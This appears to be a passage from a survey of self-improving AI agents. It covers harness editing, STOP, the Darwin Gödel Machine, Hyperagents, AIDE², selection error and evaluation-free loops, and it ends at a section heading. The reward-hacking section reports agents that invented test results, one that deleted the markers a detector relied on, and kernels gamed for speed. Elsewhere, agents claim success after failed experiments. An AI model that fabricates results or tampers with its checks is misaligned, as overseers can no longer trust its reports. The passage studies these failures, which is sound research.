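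Harness edits can make a model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve, or let it solve new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by giving agents many attempts at each task. On a set of 100 legal questions, a Meta-Harness search raised the single-attempt success rate by 25 points. But with 64 attempts per question, the original harness solved 53 questions at least once and the new one solved 56, so most of the gain came from greater reliability.

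An edit can also make a new task solvable by giving the model information it lacked. On one question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness searched for the question's wording twice and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness used the result of the first search to write the second. It found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. But the fixed model still limits how far harness edits can go. On the hardest questions of this kind, the small model with its new harness solved fewer than a model four times its size did with the old harness.

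### Do the edits work elsewhere?

Some harnesses have transferred well to new tasks and models. Hu and colleagues tested agents on one set of mathematics problems after Meta Agent Search had designed them for another. The best scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best human-designed agent. The agents also beat human designs at reading comprehension, though by a smaller margin. On ARC, an agent designed for GPT-3.5 raised the best score of a newer model, Claude Sonnet, from 39.3% to 48.3%.

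Lee and colleagues tested their mathematics harness on 200 new olympiad-level problems with five models, four of which had not been used in the search for the harness. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points compared with no retrieval. Standard keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points, so the search for a better harness added 1.3. Their text classifier averaged 73.1% accuracy on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best alternative.

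Kim and colleagues were less successful when they repeated the classification experiment with a smaller model and tested the resulting harness on three of those nine datasets. With one attempt per question, the new harness did slightly better than the original on two of them. With 64 attempts per question, it solved fewer questions than the original on all three.

Results on Terminal-Bench conflict more sharply. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that an automatic loop raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model, and that the improvements carried over to other tasks and models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same loop without the part that looks up harnesses other people had already tuned to the benchmark. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a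 harness and 34 to test it. Across three models, the average score on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search.

Wang and colleagues also found that extra attempts at a task could be a better use of computing time than improving the harness. When a model made five attempts at each task and chose the best one itself, its average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Using the same number of attempts to improve the harness gave 67.4%. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise attributes a large share of reported gains in many settings to overfitting or to extra computation during the task.

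Differences between the models may partly explain the contrast with Self-Harness. The models in Wang and colleagues' study already solved 54% to 72% of the test tasks with a single command-line tool, while the Self-Harness models initially solved 24% to 43% of their held-out tasks. A strong model may already avoid the mistakes that harness edits usually correct.

Yet harness editing also helped stronger models play unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness separately for each of 25 games, and it averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could revise only its play. It wrote its own tools, including one that compares successive screens. Each harness was for a single game, so it did not need to work on others.

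### Which models write good edits, and which benefit

Writing useful harness edits and making use of them are different abilities. Lin, Wu and colleagues measured them separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) by having some models write edits for others. Most of the edits were "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when it needs them.

Better models did not consistently write better edits. On each of three benchmarks, average gains differed by at most 3.1 percentage points depending on which model wrote the edits. On SkillsBench, edits by the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, raised scores the most, by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the two models wrote skills with the same steps in slightly different words, and both skills fixed the problem. These results are plausible if most edits are simple advice, which a weak model can easily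 write down even if it has trouble following it.

The result is less decisive than it sounds, because no writer's edits produced an average gain above 8.2 points, so a difference of 3.1 points can be a large part of the benefit.

The models' gains varied much more. The table shows each model's starting score and largest gain on SWE-bench Verified, and two measures of how it used skills on SkillsBench.

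| Model | Starting score | Largest gain, points | Runs that loaded a skill | Of those, runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

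The mid-strength models gained the most on this benchmark. The strong ones already solved most of the tasks. The weakest had the most room to improve, but it usually failed to load the skills or stopped following them partway through. In one case it treated a skill as a finished script and gave up when the first step failed, without trying the alternatives the skill listed. The pattern differed on SkillsBench, where Haiku gained the most, at 15.1 points, and Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1.

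### Why this is not yet recursive

All three systems make lasting changes that improve performance, so they count as self-improving. In the first two, that description applies to the system as a whole, because the agent that writes the edits usually isn't the one that gets better. None of the three is designed to improve how it finds edits.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces Automated Design of Agentic Systems and several similar methods to one loop: select some earlier agents, have a meta agent write a new one, evaluate it and add it to the archive. The growing archive gives the meta agent more examples, so its later designs may well be better. But the meta agent is still GPT-4 with the same instructions in round 30 as in round 1, and no agent from the archive replaces it.

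Meta-Harness edits only the harness that solves the tasks, so Lee and colleagues had to improve its search procedure themselves. They found that the written instructions for the proposer affected the quality of the search more than the number of rounds did. Refining these instructions was the most valuable change they found to the procedure, and they recommend doing so in a few short trial runs before starting a full search.

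Self-Harness comes closer, because a better harness might also help the model write better edits. But this would be a side effect, since the acceptance rule counts only solved tasks. If an edit made the model much better at diagnosing its failures but didn't immediately help it solve more tasks, both $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ would be zero, and the system would reject the edit.

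Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the side effect may be small. If a model's skill at solving tasks has little influence on the quality of its edits, a harness that makes it better at those tasks may not make it much better at improving the harness. A system would probably have to optimize for that second kind of improvement directly. Hu and colleagues had proposed this as future work in 2024, reasoning that since the meta agent is itself an agent, a system could search for better meta agents in the same way.

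## Improving the procedure that makes the improvements

Hu and colleagues suggested searching for better meta agents. To do this, a system must be able to tell which of two meta agents is better. It can have each one improve something and compare the results, but then every comparison takes two rounds of improvement. Some researchers have done this on small problems. Others have used a measure that takes less work, such as skill at programming, and assumed that skill at making improvements rises with it.

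### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, the 2023 program that rewrites its own improver, measures improvers directly. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start from a utility $u$, a function that gives any solution a score. A task is a utility together with a first solution $s$, which in their experiments is always a piece of code. An improver $I$ is a program that takes a task, queries a language model $L$ and returns a solution that should score higher:

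$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The quality of an improver is the average score of the solutions it returns over a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

An improver is also a piece of code, and $\hat{u}$ gives it a score, so improving an improver is a task like any other. In round $t$ the system applies the latest improver to itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

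The old improver appears twice on the right, once as the program that does the work and once as the code it works on.

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings.

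The first round starts with a simple improver that people wrote. It prompts GPT-4 for several better versions of whatever code it receives and returns the one with the highest score. Here it receives its own code, so GPT-4 writes several new improvers. To score each one, the system runs it five times on a basic parity solver. Each run produces a new solver, which the system tests on 20 puzzles, and the improver's score is the average accuracy of the five solvers. If one new improver works on a single draft and scores 60%, while another develops its three best drafts in parallel and scores 66%, the original improver returns the second. That program does the rewriting in the next round, so it also develops three drafts of its own successor.

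Results improved with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved the score by at least 3%. In some runs, GPT-3.5 proposed improvers that replaced bits of text at random, which did little harm to a short parity solver but damaged the improver's own, longer code. Mixtral's results declined more slowly because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

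Weng concludes that the base model has to be capable enough to improve the mechanism. The original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated solvers that ran out of time, but GPT-3.5 could not build on its first result. The method also has no safeguard against a bad round, because the program the old improver returns replaces it even if the new one is worse.

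When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, its prompt left out the parity puzzle and contained only a template with blanks for the task and the solution. This left room for general improvements. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, but by very different amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

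Many of the new improvers used known search methods. Some combined parts of good drafts, as genetic algorithms do, and others tried riskier changes early and safer ones later, as in simulated annealing. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before researchers published several of these ways of organising calls to a language model.

In this experiment, the score $\hat{u}$ measures how well an improver improves parity solvers. An improver that scores well may be no better at improving improvers, which leaves a gap in the recursion. Even with GPT-4, scores could fall from one round to the next within a single run.

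### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, avoided separate tests of editing skill by working with agents whose ordinary job is to edit code. The system starts with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and rewriting whole files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. The chance of selection rises with an agent's benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks but has nine children may therefore get fewer turns than one that solves 30% and has none. No agent's chance ever drops to zero.
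2. Let the parent edit itself. It studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature, and then receives this proposal as a programming task to carry out in its own code.
3. Test the child. It first attempts ten benchmark tasks, and if it does well enough it goes on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that solve over 40% of these and rank among the top two then attempt 140 others.
4. Keep the child if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent.

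After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so part of its apparent gain there came from fitting those tasks. The SWE-bench figures come from the tasks used in the search, so they are probably inflated too. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and required a lot of paid model access.

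The best agents had more precise tools, including one that replaces a chosen piece of text without rewriting the rest of the file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best. These changes helped with other models too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The benefit was smaller for the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

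Two comparison runs each removed one part of the method. In the first, the initial agent wrote every edit, so later agents could become better programmers but did not edit their successors. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version, so one bad edit made the following ones harder. Both runs ended with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks.

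The archive helped because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only its best agent would have dropped them. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, promotes the best agent so far and has it lead the next edit.

### Does better coding mean better self-editing?

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at editing itself. This is plausible, since both tasks consist of changing code. The tool for replacing a piece of text, for example, helps an agent repair someone else's software and change its own. Progress levelled off in the run with a fixed editor, which is evidence for the assumption because that run differed from the full system only in what wrote the edits.

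However, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor system, that an individual agent's score does not reliably predict how much its descendants will improve. An edit can raise the score without making the agent any better at deciding what to change next. For example, an agent that learns to submit its answers in exactly the form the benchmark expects will score higher at once, but its descendants may gain nothing further.

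Their remedy was to judge an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 48%. Ranking by score favours A, but B is the better ancestor. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine combines the results of all an agent's descendants to measure its potential for self-improvement. A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this measure's true value could reproduce the choices of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which also counts the later improvements that a change makes possible.

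Nobody knows the measure's true value in advance, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. A system has to estimate that value from the agent's descendants that have already been built and tested, and a new agent has none. Using the measure therefore brings back some of the work that the Darwin Gödel Machine had avoided by using coding scores.

Both findings can be true. Agents that code better may also edit better on average, which is enough for a long run to beat one with a fixed editor. But the scores of any two agents poorly predict which will have the better descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive partly protects it from this weakness by giving low-scoring agents a chance to produce descendants too.

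### Hyperagents

The assumption that an agent gets better at modifying itself as it gets better at its tasks fails more clearly outside programming. An agent that learns to write better poems does not become better at editing Python. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit the human-written routine that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit, although its agents can become better at carrying out these instructions.

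*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this routine editable by putting everything in one program. Adding a separate agent to improve the routine would leave the new agent fixed, and each further agent would have the same problem. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the job that the benchmark measures, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. The task agent starts as a single call to a model. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier results, and the number of rounds remaining. The archive works as before.

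On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, although nobody had designed them for programming. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other tasks. In one, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. Agents practised on rewards for walking forward, then wrote one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs, with 1 as a perfect score for paper review.

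| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The full system did best on both tasks, but its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The zeros in the paper review column also make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its model couldn't judge papers. Once the format was right, random guessing on an even mix of accepted and rejected papers would score about 0.5. The robot task is better evidence of new ability. Hyperagents almost always wrote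 rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted system's rewards often only made it stand tall.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agent had learned a general way of making improvements, which is the more important question for recursion. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agents fixed and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent, paired with the original task agent, gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when transferred in the same way.

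The meta agents had written tools to track their own work. One program recorded each generation's score and calculated whether recent generations were improving. A memory file stored conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that a later correction had gone too far, so the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers. The meta agent's next edit gave the reviewer clear grounds for rejection and told it to reject borderline cases. Keeping and using such records is useful in any field, which makes the transfer plausible.

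The size of the transfer is less certain, because the mathematics grader also started at zero, with answers in the wrong format. A meta agent that has learned to look at past failures will find such a fault quickly, so part of the 0.630 may come from fixing the format. In a longer test, where the whole hyperagent could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a better final agent.

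The system also improved an existing human-written grader, raising accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is unrelated to formats, though it is much smaller.

### Weco's research agent

In July 2026, Weco AI, which makes agents for machine learning research, announced an experiment that applied the same idea to such an agent. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed budget in money. In the outer loop, another research agent rewrites the inner agent's code.

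Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, grade an inner agent $a$ by its average result on $T$ tasks:

$$g(a) = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T}{T}$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of the agent's submitted solution to task $t$ on data the agent has never seen. While it works, the agent sees only a separate public score. The tasks cover machine learning, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems and the design of agent harnesses. Every agent gets the same budget, so a higher grade means better research. The outer agent sees the earlier versions and their grades, edits the best one, and keeps the new version only if its grade is higher.

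The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and began as a simplified version of AIDE, Weco's earlier research agent. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and was Weco's current product, which its engineers had spent two years developing. It also served as the human-made baseline.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites without human help, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the product agent's 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The seven gains average about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some rewrites may have been accepted by chance. The results on four benchmarks not used in the selection are therefore better evidence. The table shows the agents after 47 and 85 steps.

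| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Weather model (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| After step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Weco's product agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The final agent clearly outperformed its starting point in every area tested, but its advantage over the human-made product agent varied. The two were level on research code, and the gap was small in machine learning contests. The final agent had a large lead in programming contests, but the product agent was a weak standard there because it did no better than the simplified one. The weather forecasting result is the most surprising because none of the selection tasks resembled it, though it comes from a single task. Both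 evolved agents found nearly the same improvements to the forecasting program in all three runs, while the other two agents found comparable ones at most once.

Most of the accepted changes affect how the agent manages a long search. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One new rule, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, didn't affect which solution the agent chose in any held-out run. Rules like this make it hard to tell which changes mattered. The final agent also cheated less often on a separate set of tasks.

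Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement in their paper's title, but the eight-day run does not meet the first section's test. The product agent made all 99 rewrites, and none of the improved agents took over that job. Each accepted change altered the code that the next round would edit, but not the method of editing.

A further experiment put an improved agent in the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues call it the "ignition test", because they expect accelerating gains only if an improved agent is also better at running the loop. They had two outer agents try to improve the agent from step 47, in three runs of 50 steps each. One was a copy of that agent, and the other was Weco's product. The average final grades were 0.780 for the copy and 0.782 for the product. The copy seemed to reach that level faster, in about 20 steps compared with 40, but three runs are too few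 to establish this.

The test does show that an agent built by the loop can take over the loop without obvious harm. But a capable coding agent may not match human designers in this work. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), models had to develop agents for particular fields, and none of those agents fully surpassed the human-built ones on graduate-level science questions or SWE-bench.

### What people still fix

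Each system leaves a different part of the loop open to change.

| System | What it can change | Goal (fixed) | Evaluator (fixed) | Selection rule | Weights (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The whole improver | Better code for a given task | Average score of the resulting solutions | Editable, as part of the improver | GPT-4 in the main experiment |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Better programming | SWE-bench or Polyglot tests | Fixed archive and choice of parent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini |
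| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Better results on chosen tasks | Scores on those tasks | Fixed in the main experiments | Existing models, unchanged |
| AIDE² | The inner agent, including how it searches | Better research for a fixed budget | Hidden scores on chosen tasks | Fixed: keep the highest grade | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash |

Der Spiegel quotes a researcher named Yang as saying that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. With hyperagents, however, people decide only which files the program may edit, and the meta agent chooses what to change within them.

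Researchers keep some parts of these systems fixed, including the selection rule, so that one bad edit cannot ruin the run. The Self-Taught Optimizer could rewrite how it chose among its own drafts, and no outside check stopped a worse improver from taking over. In the later systems, agents cannot change the record of past agents or how the system chooses among them. Zhang and colleagues did a preliminary test in which hyperagents could change how the system chooses parents, and reported that this looked feasible. They kept the rule fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety and partly to see what the other changes did.

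The fixed weights limit all four systems, because the same model has to diagnose each failure and propose a fix, however good its harness becomes. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite a training script and produce a new model, but its designers left this out because of the expense.

A fixed evaluator sets a different limit. Once an agent has learned everything a test can distinguish, later versions will get the same score even if one is better, so the score cannot be used to choose between them. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes this as a ceiling that self-editing agents often reach, and reports a new method for getting past it.

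## How the systems decide that a change is an improvement

In his IBM lecture, Good asked how a machine can recognise that it has improved the way it classifies what it perceives. He thought a machine that could do this could reward itself, and so improve without giving answers for a teacher to mark. He could solve the problem in the simple case of points in space that form clusters, where a formula can measure how well a method separates them. For anything more complicated, he wanted a measure of how simple and convincing a hypothesis is. Until somebody found one, he saw nothing better to use than "a feeling of aesthetic pleasure".

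The systems in the last two sections mostly use test scores instead, so their progress depends on how good those scores are. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues observe in *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. A score can be wrong because of luck or because it measures the wrong thing. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes makes both problems worse, because it favors changes with exaggerated scores.

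### The best of fifty useless edits

Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of a certain kind. It drafts 50 edits to its harness, none of which makes any difference, and the system tries each edited version on 40 tasks. The versions will solve 20 tasks on average, but some will be luckier than others. If $F(k)$ is the chance that one version solves at most $k$ tasks, the chance that all 50 solve at most $k$ is $F(k)^{50}$, and the expected score of the best version is

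$$E[\text{best}] = \sum_{k=0}^{39}\left(1 - F(k)^{50}\right) \approx 27.0.$$

The winner will solve about 27 of the 40 tasks, or 68%, although its true success rate is still 50%. In 98% of such searches, it will solve at least 25. This is called selection error, and it occurs because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If the developers then test the winner on 40 new tasks, they should expect it to solve 20.

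Larger tests reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. With 400 tasks, the best of the 50 useless versions would still score about 56%, and with 4,000 tasks about 52%. Testing more candidates increases the error, so the best of 500 useless versions would score about 74% on the original 40 tasks.

The example is close to the worst case, because real tasks differ in difficulty, and a task that the agent always or never solves adds no luck to the comparison. But a loop repeats the selection every round. In Weco's system, each round edits the agent with the highest grade so far, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search. Suppose a useless rewrite gets a grade that is 0.010 too high. The system adopts it, and will then probably reject a later rewrite that really adds 0.006, because that rewrite has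 to beat the inflated grade.

### When a held-out set stops being held out

A held-out set guards against edits that only fit the tasks they came from. But using held-out scores to decide which edits to keep introduces selection error, even if the model never sees the held-out tasks.

Self-Harness tests each edit on two sets of tasks and keeps it if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. If an edit has no effect and luck is equally likely to raise or lower each score, it has about a one in four chance of passing, or slightly more if scores sometimes tie. A run that tests 20 such edits would keep five or six of them on average. The rule removes most edits that do serious harm, but passing it is weak evidence that an edit helps.

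A reliable final measurement needs a third set of tasks that researchers use only once and never to make a decision. Wang and colleagues set aside 34 tasks for this purpose in their Terminal-Bench study and found no average gain on them. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. When the same loop used one set of tasks both to search for a harness and to measure it, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

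Harness edits may still help on new tasks despite this result. Wang and colleagues chose each harness by its score on only 10 tasks, which made the choice very noisy, and they allowed only five rounds of search. With 34 final tasks and two runs per model, a real gain of a few points could also have gone undetected. But the result casts doubt on whether the rise from 69.7% to 77.0% in *Agentic Harness Engineering* reflects general improvement. The full version of that loop also looks up harnesses already tuned to the benchmark, so a harness can pick up hints about the tasks it will later be tested on, without any attempt to cheat.

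### Raising the score without improving

Selection error happens by chance, but reward hacking depends on the agent's ability, because an agent that gets better at searching also gets better at finding faults in the test.

Zhang and colleagues found that some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents claimed to have run tests they had never run, and invented the results. The researchers asked the system to correct this and scored the agents with a detector that relied on markers the harness recorded whenever a tool actually ran. Despite an instruction not to change the markers, one agent scored highly by removing the code that recorded them, which left the detector with nothing to check against. H59, a Eurisko heuristic, had similarly corrupted Lenat's records by crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

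Reward hacking can also happen without tampering, when a score doesn't reflect what it is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares how agents performed on tests they could see with how they performed on more realistic ones, across thousands of runs by three leading models. The agents worked on algorithms and on GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor.

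To test Weco's agents, Srikanth and colleagues had each one make kernels run as fast as it could when timed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the starting agent hacked its reward in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and program, the final agent in 32%, and Weco's human-made agent in 39%. Weco's earlier announcement, as reported by the technology site Noqta, gave rates of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final agent, and 42% for the human-made agent.

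Noqta credits the fall to the hidden grade. The system chose between agents by their results on hidden data, so a trick that raised only the public score gained nothing. This is plausible, but Weco used the hidden grade throughout and reported no comparison run without it. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that hidden data will decide its score. The case counts are also small: 55% of 38 is 21 cases, 32% is 12, and the human-made agent's 39% is 15.

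### Harder tests, or no tests

A test cannot guide improvement if every candidate passes it or every one fails. Autodata, a system by Kulikov and colleagues (2026) that Weng describes, is designed to produce tasks between these extremes. One model, the challenger, writes problems. A weak solver and a strong solver attempt them, and a judge checks their answers. The system looks for problems that the strong solver gets right and the weak one gets wrong, and it uses the results to revise the challenger's instructions.

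The strong solver's success is evidence that a problem has an answer, and the weak solver's failure is evidence that it isn't trivial. But self-improvement most needs new tests where the strong solver fails, and there the method can't show whether a problem is too hard for the solver or faulty. Weng points out that Autodata's problems train only the weak solver, which may just be catching up with a model that already exists.

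Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In their system, ELITE, an agent reads its own code, proposes seven specific improvements and builds seven versions of itself, each with one improvement. Simple programs check that each version runs, keeps the necessary interfaces and changes only permitted files. The model then reads the code of the versions that pass, looks for improvements that overlap or conflict, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones. If the new version passes a stricter check, it becomes the next agent.

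In one round, for example, one version reported whether a command had failed but timed out when the command produced a lot of output. Another read all the output but did not report failures. In a trial, the combined version returned all 100,000 lines of output and the correct error code.

The table compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three start from the same agent and use the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs for each of the three systems.

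| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 5 | $8 |

The two Gödel machines used scores on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and they gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Much of the improvement on those 60 tasks is probably real and not selection error, because ELITE gained nearly as much on them without using any scores. The starting agent seems to have had easily fixed faults that mattered a lot on SWE-bench Pro. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven single-change versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. When most sensible edits help this much, testing them to choose between them adds little.

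In that run, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added only 5 points, and the score fell twice along the way. ELITE could not detect these falls, because Ren and colleagues measured the scores only after the run. Good edits may become rarer as an agent improves, which would make the lack of a test a bigger problem. ELITE also improved an established agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other two benchmarks, though in a single run.

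"Evaluation-free" is also a slight exaggeration. The model evaluates the edits when it reads the code, and the system needs its simple checks. Without them, it averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Another variant kept the version that scored best on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks instead of combining all seven versions. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, which is consistent with overfitting to the benchmark used for selection.

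### What a program can check

Weng notes that automatic search works well on problems such as matrix multiplication, GPU kernels and programming contests, where a program can score each attempt. It works less well when evaluation is slow or ambiguous.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much a reliable check helps. Their models made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. When the task's own tests identified a correct attempt, the average score rose by 14.4 points, from 67.6% to 82.0%. When the models chose an attempt themselves, the score rose by only 4.1 points, less than a third as much. Harness editing without tests lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

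Even an exact check covers only part of what people want from a piece of work.

| Work | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the theorem matters |
| GPU kernel | Its output, and its speed in isolation | Its speed in normal use |
| Software repair | Whether the tests pass | Whether the code will be easy to maintain |
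| Research project | Whether the experiments run | Whether the question was worth asking |

As an example of the third row, suppose an agent fixes a login page by copying 200 lines of code into a second file. The tests pass, and the benchmark counts the fix as a success. Two years later, a programmer corrects a security fault in one copy and misses the other. Weng observes that training rarely accounts for such maintenance problems, or for whether old features keep working and future faults are easy to trace. A benchmark could measure these things only by following the code through years of further changes.

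The choice of research problems is harder still to evaluate. Suppose one agent chooses projects that succeed 10% of the time and an improved version chooses projects that succeed 15% of the time. That is a large improvement, but detecting it reliably by ordinary statistical standards would take about 700 projects from each version. If each project takes months, this is too slow for a self-improvement loop, which has to use a quicker substitute, such as another model's opinion of the proposal. The agent may then learn to propose projects that this model rates highly, whether or not they are more likely to succeed.

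Agents can't yet reliably judge their own research either. Weng describes a study by Trehan and Chopra (2026) in which agents tried to turn four research ideas into papers and completed only one. The model repeatedly reported success after noisy or failed experiments. Yang, the researcher Der Spiegel interviewed, thinks a loop may stop after its first round if the AI can't tell whether what it developed is any good.

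### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

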